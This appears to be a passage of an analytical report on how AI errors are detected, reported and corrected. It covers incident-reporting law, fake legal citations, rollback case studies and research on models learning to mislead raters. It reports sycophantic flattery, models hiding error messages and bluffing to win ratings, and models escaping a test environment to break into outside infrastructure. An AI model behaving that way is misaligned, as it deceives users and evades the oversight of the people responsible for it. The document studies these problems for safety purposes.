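Researchers are trying to identify AI-written code without labels. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) trained a classifier on 33,580 pull requests from five agents, using 41 features such as the length of the description and the share of comments in the code. The classifier identified the right agent with an F1 score of 97.2%, where 100% means no missed cases or false alarms. However, choosing among five known agents is easier than finding AI-written lines in a file that people have also edited. The researchers have yet to test whether the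 fingerprints stay the same over time, and a new model might well write differently.

Even a correct label usually names only the tool. The entries on the lab's dashboard list "Claude Code" or "Devin" but not the model version or the prompt, and many tools let programmers choose among several models. The census recommends a standard label for AI contributions in Git. If that label also included the model version and a session number, the developer could look for the original request, provided it still had the logs.

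Telling a model's developer about a bug could bring a large benefit because many programmers use the same few models. Zhao notes that the same bug can then appear in many projects. Fixing it in one project protects only that project's users. A developer that learned of the pattern could stop its model from writing the bug again. But an advisory goes to the users and maintainers of the faulty program, and nothing in the process sends it to the model's developer.

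### The EU's rules and their new dates

In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" AI systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products that EU safety law already covers. The original dates were 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2027 for built-in ones. Other parts of the Act did start to apply on 2 August 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

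For high-risk systems, the Act imposes two duties that are relevant to errors discovered late. The broader one is post-market monitoring. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance "actively and systematically" throughout its life, including data from deployers. The duty has no minimum level of harm, so it could cover a recruitment tool that regularly misreads dates on CVs. How thorough the monitoring will be depends partly on guidance that the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to adopt, including a template for monitoring plans.

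The other duty is to report serious incidents. An incident is serious if it leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must normally report it within 15 days, but the limit is ten days for a death and two for a disruption of infrastructure. The time runs from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident, so a mistake discovered months later is still reportable, but one that nobody discovers never becomes reportable.

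After the report, the provider must investigate and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later search for the causes. This rule makes sense for AI because an engineer could otherwise replace the faulty version before anyone examined it.

Sidhu and colleagues compared the Commission's draft report template with others. The Commission's template covers the product's registration number and software version, what went wrong, and the likely cause. A definite root cause is not needed until the final report. An investigator would learn which product to look at but might need to request the prompt and output separately.

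These duties fall mainly on the system's provider, which is often not the company that trained the model. A firm that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model would report to its national authority. The Act also requires deployers to tell the provider about any serious incident they identify. If the authority can't finish its investigation because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can ask the EU's AI Office to obtain that information, and the AI Office has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. Regulators can use this process to trace an error in a product back to the model. A company that makes both the model and the system generally reports directly to the AI Office.

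Probably none of this would apply to the bookkeeping chatbot. Summarising a cleaning contract isn't on the list of high-risk uses, and an extra year of fees is unlikely to count as serious harm to property. The recruitment tool is on the list, but if it misreads one date and one applicant loses an interview as a result, the provider could reasonably conclude that this isn't a serious incident.

Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, a draft of the code of practice for these developers went further than the other schemes. It asked for a root-cause analysis that describes, as far as possible, the outputs that led to the incident and what contributed to them.

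The incidents that have tested these rules so far have been very different from ordinary errors. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the public and the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) considers this incident reportable but warns that similar ones in future may not be. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU has been investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations, and that it is unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. If it is unclear whether developers must report a break-in, they are unlikely to report an ordinary error such as a wrong date.

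### US medical devices and California's law

The US Food and Drug Administration has required reports on medical devices for decades, and its rules also cover AI software that it regulates as a device. A manufacturer must report within 30 days of learning that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to do so if it happened again. Hospitals must report deaths to both the agency and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within ten working days. The law therefore requires the organisation that uses the device to inform the company that makes it, but no rule requires the bookkeeping firm to do the same.

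If an AI tool misses a cancer on a mammogram, the error might still go unreported. The hospital would have to connect a diagnosis made months later with the earlier scan and decide that the tool had contributed to the delay. Every screening tool misses some cancers, so staff may regard a single miss as part of the tool's known error rate rather than as a malfunction. The reporting rules also don't apply when a doctor asks a general chatbot that isn't a regulated device. Doctors and patients can report problems voluntarily, but such problems are under-reported, as they are in voluntary drug safety systems.

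California's frontier-AI law, SB 53, requires the developer to report only extreme events, called "critical safety incidents". Sidhu and colleagues list the four kinds: unauthorised access to a model's trained parameters that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The developer has 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York has adopted the same definition.

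The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* puts the threshold for a catastrophic risk at fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage, and only certain kinds of catastrophe count. If a wrong notice period cost each customer $5,000, the model would have to mislead 200,000 customers to cause a billion dollars in damage, and that loss would probably still not be a kind that counts.

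A report under the law must give the nature and date of the incident and state whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The public can also submit reports but can't read them. CalMatters (2025) explains that the reports are exempt from public-records requests and go to the governor and legislators, possibly with trade secrets removed. From 2027, the state will publish a report on the incidents. If a developer corrected a model after such an incident, an outsider might learn of the correction only from that report, or not at all.

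### Fake citations in court

Courts are unusually good at catching AI-invented case citations, because the opposing side and the judge both have reason to look up the cases a lawyer cites, and a failed search is strong evidence that a case doesn't exist. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public list of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. The list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, records the party, the penalty and, where possible, the AI tool.

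By 10 October 2026 the list had 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded it and counted 587 US entries involving lawyers:

| Entry for the AI tool | US lawyer cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "Implied" | 321 | 55% |
| "Unidentified" | 145 | 25% |
| Named | 117 | 20% |
| Blank or other | 4 | 1% |

So the tool is known in about one case in five. An earlier count, in Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (2025), found a higher share, with the tool identified in 34 of 114 US cases (30%) up to October 2025. Courts may have become less interested in the tool as these cases became routine, but the two counts also differ somewhat in how cases were selected.

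About half of the named tools in each count were versions of ChatGPT or, in Vaquill's count, GPT models. Most lawyers may have used ChatGPT, so this doesn't show that it invents more cases than its rivals. The name "ChatGPT" also covers many models released over several years, and Pfefferkorn's count included in-house versions and an app built on ChatGPT. OpenAI would need the date, the prompt and preferably the account to find the conversation. In Fletcher v. Experian, a 2026 appeal, the lawyer named two legal research services among her sources, and the court didn't determine whether either had produced the errors.

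Judges rarely need to know which tool produced a false citation, because lawyers are responsible for every citation they file and the penalty doesn't depend on the tool. In Mata v. Avianca, the best-known case, two lawyers submitted at least six non-existent decisions from ChatGPT in 2023. When the court questioned the decisions, the lawyers supplied copies of them, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to each judge falsely named as an author. An order like this may make lawyers more careful, but it doesn't notify the developer of the error.

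A lawsuit against the developer itself could do more, because each side can demand records from the other. But it is hard to find a public case in which such a suit traced a factual error to a particular model version and the developer then changed the model. A settlement might lead to a change that neither side announces.

Fake citations in legal filings should be among the easiest AI errors to trace, because someone checks them soon after the lawyer uses the tool, they have an exact text and date, and the lawyer is available to answer questions. But in most cases the public record doesn't identify the tool. A complete record must be much less likely for a wrong answer that comes to light a year later in a private dispute.

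### Errors traced to a fix

Some companies have traced late-discovered errors to a cause and issued a correction. Waymo traced its cars' school-bus violations to a software release and updated the whole fleet, although violations continued. Anthropic traced complaints about Claude Code to specific changes and reversed or fixed each one. Both companies developed the software and ran the service themselves, so they had logs and could connect a fault to a release. In both cases, the fault also came from a recent change and affected many users. Engineers have no such starting point for an error that a model has made since its first day in one answer out of 5,000.

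There are also well-documented cases in which someone fixed the AI's output, but the AI itself may not have been corrected. The Georgia Tech dashboard attributes a flaw in OpenClaw to code from Claude Code. OpenClaw was supposed to accept messages only from approved accounts, but it checked the sender's display name as well as the account's fixed ID, so anyone could get in by using an approved ID as their display name. Version 2026.2.22 no longer has the flaw. The public entry doesn't show whether Anthropic learned of it or whether later versions of Claude still make the same mistake.

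*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) describes a case in which GitHub Copilot introduced a weakness into the open-source project hysteria2 that could have let an attacker run commands. A later commit, also written with Copilot's help, removed it. GitHub makes Copilot and hosts the project's code, so it could in principle have linked the two commits and used them to improve the tool, but whether it did so isn't public.

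Few complete cases are public, perhaps because developers cannot trace most errors to an output, or perhaps because they trace and fix many without telling anyone. They have reasons not to publish, since customers' data is confidential, a description of a security flaw can help attackers, and few companies like to advertise their mistakes. Developers can also correct errors without tracing any of them individually. For example, OpenAI trained reward models on answers that users had flagged as non-factual, so a single complaint could have contributed to the improvement without anyone connecting it to a particular fix.

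Outsiders can't distinguish these explanations by counting published cases. Two developers could each receive 1,000 reports of wrong answers in a year and publish no examples, but one might match 20 reports to a stored output and fix two faults, while the other matches 700, reproduces 300 and makes changes that resolve 120. A buyer or regulator could ask each developer for those totals, along with the typical time from the original answer to the report and from the report to the fix. Developers could provide these figures without revealing anything about a customer, and one that couldn't produce them probably doesn't know what happened to its reports.

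## Release and rollback decisions based on user signals

A developer can judge an update without tracing each complaint to its cause, by comparing ratings, usage and complaints before and after the change. If they get worse, it can withdraw the update. OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of three occasions when this process went badly. In one, favourable user signals contributed to OpenAI's release of a bad update. In the other two, Anthropic's users noticed faults that the company's own tests had missed.

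### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. It combined several changes, including the new reward based on thumbs ratings, better use of memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

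The update had generally done well in offline evaluations, which use fixed test questions instead of real users, and a small A/B test suggested that users liked it. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for invented facts and deception mainly to track progress, and none of its launch tests measured sycophancy. Some experienced staff who tried the model thought its behaviour felt slightly off.

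OpenAI launched the model because users who had tried it responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025) thinks the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the expert testers.

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. But according to The Decoder's summary of New York Times reporting, the team responsible for the model's tone found this version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. The version had done best in A/B tests because users returned more often. If that account is right, OpenAI gave more weight to return visits than to a specific warning.

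OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. To limit the damage, it changed the system prompt late that night, which is the set of instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

User feedback therefore contributed to both the launch and the withdrawal. This may be because an A/B test counts preferences but doesn't measure how serious the objections are. If 55% of people prefer the flattering version, it wins, even if some of the other 45% find it alarming. After a public launch, those people can explain what alarmed them and give examples.

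OpenAI promised in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That could help when people come to regret a flattering answer, but it would help less with the practice manager's contract summary, which satisfied her for three months.

### Three faults in Claude's servers

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (17 September 2025) describes three faults that overlapped in August and early September. The first began on 5 August, when Anthropic's system started sending some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers, which were set up for a coming version that could take in much longer texts. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, but a routine change on 29 August in how Anthropic spread its traffic raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to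 the same wrong server, so some users got a series of poor answers while others saw nothing unusual.

The other two faults began on 25 August. The second fault, a configuration mistake, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or syntax errors into code. The third was in the step that selects the next token, a word or piece of a word. A shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this problem until engineers removed it, believing they had fixed the cause.

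Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic found the first reports hard to distinguish from normal variation and started investigating only late in the month, when the reports became more frequent and persistent. A hypothetical example suggests why. If a developer gets 6,000 ratings a week and 80% are positive, chance can move the weekly figure by about a percentage point either way. If only 60% of ratings for misrouted answers are positive, misrouting 0.8% of requests lowers the overall figure by 0.16 points, less than the variation expected from chance, while misrouting 16% lowers it by 3.2 points.

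The developer could find the smaller fault sooner by comparing ratings from different servers. About 48 of the 6,000 ratings would come from misrouted requests, and a 60% positive share among them would be unlikely if nothing were wrong. But a developer that compares 100 groups this way should expect about five false alarms at the usual 95% threshold, so a bad result is only a reason to look further.

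Willison (2025) remarks in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that complaints that a model has got worse often turn out to be mistaken, which makes scepticism about them understandable. In this case, though, Anthropic confirmed that Opus 4.1 had been worse for 56.5 hours.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and could still pass the tests. Privacy controls also kept engineers from examining many of the affected conversations, and the company had no clear way to connect complaints with recent changes to its systems. When negative reports jumped on 29 August, the day of the traffic change, nobody immediately linked the two.

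Anthropic reversed the configuration mistake on 2 September and corrected the routing on 4 September, but the routing fix did not reach every platform until 18 September. It also undid the token-selection change, including for Sonnet 4, where it could not reproduce the fault. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users whose detailed reports had helped it isolate the faults.

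Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and planned to run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, a Hacker News commenter who was struck by the apparent absence of unit tests, which automatically check that one piece of code returns the right result. Such a test might have caught the token-selection fault without any user complaints. But the fault came and went with unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were on, so a test could also have missed it.

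### Three changes to Claude Code

On 4 March 2026, Anthropic made medium the default reasoning effort in Claude Code because some users had complained that the model thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In the company's tests, the medium setting gave slightly worse results but much faster answers on most tasks. Users soon reported that the tool seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added notices and a selector to make the setting easier to change, but most people stayed on medium. After more complaints, the company reversed the decision on 7 April.

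Users can easily see a frozen screen but have to check code to notice that it is slightly worse, so their feedback can push a developer to favor speed over accuracy. The telemetry was also easy to misread, because most users kept the new default even though many customers disliked its effects.

The second change, on 26 March, contained the bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had sat idle for an hour. It got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause, and they fixed the bug on 10 April. When Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 didn't.

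The third change, made on 16 April, was an instruction limiting the model to 25 words between actions and 100 words in most final answers. Weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop, and it removed the instruction on 20 April. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the underlying model never changed, so testing it outside the product would have found nothing.

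Users can be right that a product has got worse but wrong about when or why, even when they have much better evidence than a general impression. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, describes an analysis apparently by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD. It found that Claude had moved from reading several files before changing anything to editing almost at once, and that it made more mistakes. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that the analysis probably misread part of the data, because Anthropic had hidden the model's reasoning from view without reducing it. The analysis also dated the shift from late February into early March, so the shift began before the first of Anthropic's three changes.

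### Changes that users could compare

| Fault | Began | Fix or rollback | Days | What users could notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | 24 April 2025 | 28 April | 4 | Flattery and easy agreement |
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 | Worse answers for some people |
| Corrupted text | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 | Foreign characters, broken code |
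| Faulty token selection | 25 August 2025 | 4 to 12 September | 10 to 18 | Occasional odd answers |
| Lower reasoning effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 | A less capable tool |
| Deleted reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 | Forgetfulness and repetition |
| Limit on length | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 | Poorer code |

The two Anthropic cases are the strongest evidence that user reports are useful. The company had evaluations, code reviews and staff who used the product every day, but it still needed outsiders to establish that something was wrong. A developer that ignored complaints because they are biased and incomplete would have taken longer to fix these faults.

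But every fault in the table was a change, which users could notice because they knew how the product had behaved the week before. If a model has misread notice periods since its first day, users have no correct behavior to compare it with. The practice manager couldn't have reported a decline, because she had never seen the chatbot get a notice period right.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, cites tests by the security company Veracode in which Claude Opus 4.7 introduced a security vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. A programmer who switched between these models would have had almost no change to notice, although about half of the tasks produced unsafe code. OpenAI's models introduced vulnerabilities in around 30% of tasks, so a comparison with a rival can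 reveal a constant fault, but only to someone who tests for it. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, warned that novice developers wouldn't catch the flaws in Claude's code.

The three cases also can't show what share of bad updates users catch. They became public because users noticed them. If an update in the same period had made contract summaries slightly less accurate but just as fluent, users might not have complained, and then there would have been no investigation to publish.

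### Which signals may stop a launch

A release procedure can treat user complaints as a reason to stop an update, even though praise from users can't establish that the updated system's answers are correct.

| Signal | Effect on the launch | Evidence of accuracy? |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of a random sample finds more errors | Blocks it | Yes, for the kinds of output in the sample |
| New version fails a test it used to pass | Blocks it | Yes, for the errors the test covers |
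| Expert testers think something is wrong | Delays it until someone investigates | Not yet |
| Ratings fall or complaints rise | Delays it until someone reads a sample | Not yet |
| Ratings, acceptance or return visits rise | Supports it if the checks above are clear | No |

A drop in ratings shouldn't automatically block an update, because ratings can also fall when an update helps users catch mistakes, for example by quoting the notice clause beside each summary.

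Testing for known errors is the protection that takes the least effort. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, including those in the support queue, and expecting a pass rate of nearly 100% on tasks the system already handles. The manager's contract could become one of these tasks. Anthropic also warns that such tests can create false confidence if they don't match how people use the product, so the procedure also needs a random sample.

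### When experts and ratings disagree

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over invented facts, deception, unreliability or problems with personality, even when A/B tests look good and the only evidence is an indirect measure or a tester's judgement. This rule is sensible for delaying a launch, but "it feels off" is a poor basis for a final decision. The developer can ask the testers for examples, write down what the examples have in common, and have other people check for it in answers from both versions without knowing which version produced each answer.

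The bookkeeping firm might find, for instance, that 55% of users prefer the new version's summaries but its accountants distrust them. The firm has reviewers check 550 summaries from each version against the contracts, and they find errors in 44 from the new version (8%) and 22 from the old one (4%). The difference is four percentage points, with a margin of error of about three, so the accountants are probably right and the firm should keep the old version.

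The users' preference would deserve more weight if the two versions had made equally few errors and the accountants had merely disliked the shorter sentences. Users are good judges of whether an answer is too long, too slow or unpleasant to read. They can also judge some trade-offs better than the company can. For example, Anthropic's tests found that medium effort reduced quality only slightly, but its customers said they would rather wait for better work.

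Sycophancy makes release decisions harder, because users may enjoy behaviour that harms them. A majority preference therefore doesn't resolve the experts' objection, and the developer has to decide what behaviour it is willing to sell. Experts can be wrong too, so an objection should lead to a check with a deadline. Without a deadline, one uneasy tester could delay a useful correction indefinitely.

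### Rolling out an update gradually

In a gradual rollout, a developer gives the new version to perhaps 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone. It should choose them at random and keep a similar group on the old version, so that both groups experience the same holidays, outages and news. Volunteers are useful for finding problems but tend to be more engaged than other users, so they make a poor comparison group. The developer also needs to record which version produced each answer.

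The size of each release stage should depend on what the developer hopes to detect. Suppose an update doubles the error rate from 4% to 8%, users notice 30% of errors and report 5% of those they notice, and 0.5% of correct answers draw a complaint. Total complaints would rise only from 5.4 to 5.8 per thousand answers. For an 80% chance of detecting the change, the developer would need about 550,000 answers from each version if it relied on complaints, but about 550 from each if it checked the answers directly.

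Sorting the valid complaints from the rest would reduce the 550,000 to about 39,000. But if the update doubled errors and also made them half as noticeable, valid complaints would stay at 0.6 per thousand and would not reveal the problem at any volume of traffic. An early stage of a rollout should therefore include an audit as well as complaint monitoring.

Each stage also has to last long enough. Anthropic has promised "soak periods" for changes that might make Claude Code less capable, during which a change stays with a limited group before wider release. A soak test made up of short sessions would have missed the bug that appeared only after an hour of idleness. No ordinary soak period would cover the three months before the manager learned of her mistake. For errors like hers, the firm could leave a small random group on the old version for several months and compare the share of customers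 in each group who have a cancellation refused. The disadvantage is that those customers miss out if the new version is better.

Releasing one change at a time makes a fault easier to trace. Reversing just one of Anthropic's three overlapping changes to Claude Code could not have revealed all three. But the GPT-4o update showed that testing changes separately isn't enough, so the final combination also needs its own test.

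Before launch, the developer should decide what would trigger a rollback and who can order one, and it should keep the old version ready to run. It can roll back before it knows what caused the problem. OpenAI was still investigating when it restored the earlier GPT-4o, and Anthropic reversed the token-selection change for Sonnet 4 without ever reproducing the fault on that model.

A rollback doesn't correct answers that people have already used. Faulty code stays in customers' programs and wrong dates stay in their calendars. Anthropic's incident log listed the affected models and dates, so a customer that had kept its own records could identify which outputs to recheck. The bookkeeping firm could find every contract summary that the faulty version wrote for its customers and check the notice periods against the contracts before the deadlines pass.

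## What models learn from feedback by users who miss errors

When developers train a model on users' ratings, they reward it for mistakes that users approve of. In a simple example, two models each answer 85% of questions correctly. On the other 15%, one model admits that it doesn't know, and the other gives a confident wrong answer. Users rate correct answers +1 and admissions of not knowing 0. They catch 20% of the wrong answers and rate those −1, but they believe the rest and rate them +1.

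| Contribution to the average rating | Model that admits ignorance | Model that bluffs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (85%) | +0.85 | +0.85 |
| Admissions of ignorance (15%) | 0 | none |
| Bluffs that users believe (12%) | none | +0.12 |
| Bluffs that users catch (3%) | none | −0.03 |
| Average rating | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| True value, counting every error as −1 | 0.85 | 0.70 |

The bluffing model gets better ratings, although its answers are less valuable. If users catch a fraction d of the bluffs, the average rating of a bluff is (1 − d) − d, or 1 − 2d, so bluffing improves ratings whenever users catch fewer than half of the bluffs.

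The threshold depends on how people rate. Many users dislike being told "I don't know". If they rate it −0.5 on average, bluffing scores better than admitting ignorance at any detection rate below 75%. People who catch a bluff may also be more likely to leave a rating than people who believe it. If they are 2.5 times as likely, the typical ratio that Morandi and Viswanathan assume for dissatisfied users, bluffing scores better only below about 29%. At a detection rate of 20%, it scores better in all these cases.

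Users also rate polished bluffs higher than clumsy ones because they catch fewer of them. If users catch 60% of clumsy bluffs and 10% of polished ones, clumsy bluffs get an average rating of −0.2 and polished ones +0.8. Training on these ratings would make clumsy bluffs rarer and polished ones more common, so users would catch a smaller share of bluffs overall and make fewer complaints per error.

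Training makes highly rated answers more likely regardless of why they were rated highly, so none of this requires a model that intends to deceive anyone. Users aren't the only source of the problem. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, summarises a 2025 argument by Kalai and colleagues that standard training and tests also reward confident guessing over admitting ignorance.

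### What raters can't see

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) proved a theorem about training a model on ratings from people who see only part of what it does. ChatGPT users, for example, rate answers drawn from web pages they haven't read, much as the practice manager rated a summary of a contract she hadn't read.

For any piece of behaviour, G is its true value and G_obs is the value it seems to have to the rater. J and J_obs are the averages of these over everything the model does. With unlimited feedback, RLHF favours the model with the highest J_obs, which may not have the highest J. A rater can be wrong about a piece of behaviour in two ways:

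- Overestimation error: E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G), when the behaviour looks better than it is.
- Underestimation error: E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs), when it looks worse than it is.

Lang and colleagues compare the model that looks best to raters with the model that is truly best, and define two possible faults in the first:

- Deceptive inflation: its average overestimation error is higher than the best model's, and so is its J_obs.
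- Overjustification: its average underestimation error is lower than the best model's, and so is its J.

By the theorem, if the model that looks best isn't truly best, and the truly best model doesn't look best, then the model that looks best must have at least one of these faults. This is because J_obs equals J plus the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. The model that looks best has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best model, so its overestimation error must be higher, its underestimation error must be lower, or both.

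The bluffing model is a case of deceptive inflation. Users value each bluff they believe at +1, but it is worth −1, so they overestimate it by 2. These bluffs make up 12% of answers, so the average overestimation error is 0.24, the gap between 0.94 and 0.70.

Overjustification can happen without any false statement. Suppose a short, correct summary of the cleaning contract is worth 1.0 to the manager, but she rates it 0.6 because she suspects it left something out. A much longer summary that quotes every clause is worth only 0.8 to her because it takes longer to read, and she rates it 0.8. Training on her ratings would favour the long summary. She would no longer underestimate the model's work, but she would get a less useful summary.

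Lang and colleagues use software installation as their example. In one version, the model can hide error messages, so a failed installation looks the same in the log as one it never attempted. If the person reading the log rarely suspects that errors were hidden, training favours hiding them. In another version, a successful installation leaves no message unless the model turns on a detailed log, which the person dislikes reading. If the person tends to assume that no message means no installation, training favours the detailed log. In small experiments with simulated ratings, the trained model switched between behaviours almost exactly where the theory predicted.

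The theorem assumes that the same behaviour always leaves the same visible evidence, although different behaviours may leave identical evidence. It also assumes that raters tend to prefer whatever seems more valuable to them, and that they judge from what they see, without knowing how the model generally behaves.

A rater who knew the bluffing model's exact habits and reasoned perfectly wouldn't overrate it. She would know that 12 of every 97 answers she found no error in were wrong, so she would value each of those 97 at about 0.75 instead of 1. The average rating would then be 0.70, the true value. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, and a new chatbot user doesn't have such knowledge.

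More ratings might not solve the problem, even if the developer knew exactly what raters could see. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the model used the trick for hiding errors, so the developer can't learn from the ratings how much people would value each approach if they could tell them apart. Accounting for the rater's limited view led to the right behaviour in three of four simulated cases where ordinary training chose the wrong one, although the researchers attributed one of those three successes to luck.

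The theorem doesn't give an estimate of how large the faults will be. It also applies to the best possible model under unlimited feedback, and real training stops well before that. Experiments are needed to find out whether ordinary training produces models that mislead people.

### Evaluators who missed more errors after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models of about seven billion parameters, far weaker than current products, to answer questions about long passages or to write short programs. For each question, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice.

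The researchers used two rewards for the questions. One came from a reward model that imitated people's judgements of this kind of argument, and the other from a model trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers. For programming, they didn't have enough human ratings, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated the evaluators in a pilot study, who had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

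The researchers then recruited 35 experienced readers for the questions and 10 students with programming experience for the code. Evaluators had three minutes per question or ten per program, and earned more when they judged correctly. They didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
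|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models became barely more accurate, but evaluators approved more of their outputs. The paper's abstract reports that false positives, meaning wrong outputs that evaluators approved, rose by 24.1% on the questions and 18.3% on programming. These figures are percentage points, and the relative increases were 59% and 62%.

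With the task-specific reward, the detection rate on the questions fell from 59% to 35%, counting unsure evaluators as having caught the error. That drop would take the rate from above the threshold in the bluffing example to below it. The evaluators could read the passage and were paid to find errors, so ordinary users would probably catch fewer.

After training, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but more likely to pass the evaluators' own tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program. But the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote, while the earlier one often failed the first test.

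Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. These models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that the flawed rewards were responsible.

### The missing passages

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll seriously challenged these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They had planned to build on the experiment, but when they ran its code, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

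The code cut each passage off after about 480 tokens, although the average passage had about 5,000. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages and estimated that 86% to 88% didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The model being trained therefore usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't identify it because it didn't receive the passage at all. The main way to get a higher reward was to argue more persuasively.

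Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, a newer model and the full passage for both models. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the conflict between reward and accuracy disappeared. When they shortened the passage again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though the reward still did not rise at the expense of accuracy. The missing text therefore explains most of the difference in accuracy, while the original conflict probably also depended on the older model or how it was prompted.

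The replicators reran only one of the three setups and didn't run a new study with human evaluators. A model that is right 72% of the time could still argue persuasively for its wrong answers. They found milder problems in the programming task, where the experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs. This may have encouraged the model to write dense, hard-to-read code.

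Wen said the reward model was deliberately shown only part of the passage because human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen all of it either. The setup is therefore poor evidence of what happens when a developer gives its raters the source. It more closely resembles the practice manager's situation, except that her chatbot had the contract and could have learned to give the right notice period if someone had rewarded it for doing so.

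Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, but they argue that this experiment is weak evidence of how strong the incentive is in ordinary training. The increases of 24.1 and 18.3 points are best read as results from an unusually bad setup with old models.

### Made-up citations

Naboulsi looked for a similar effect in models that other organisations had trained and released. The study compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions that had further training. It covered models of 8 to 72 billion parameters and used 900 questions about law, science and medicine, some of which had no correct citation.

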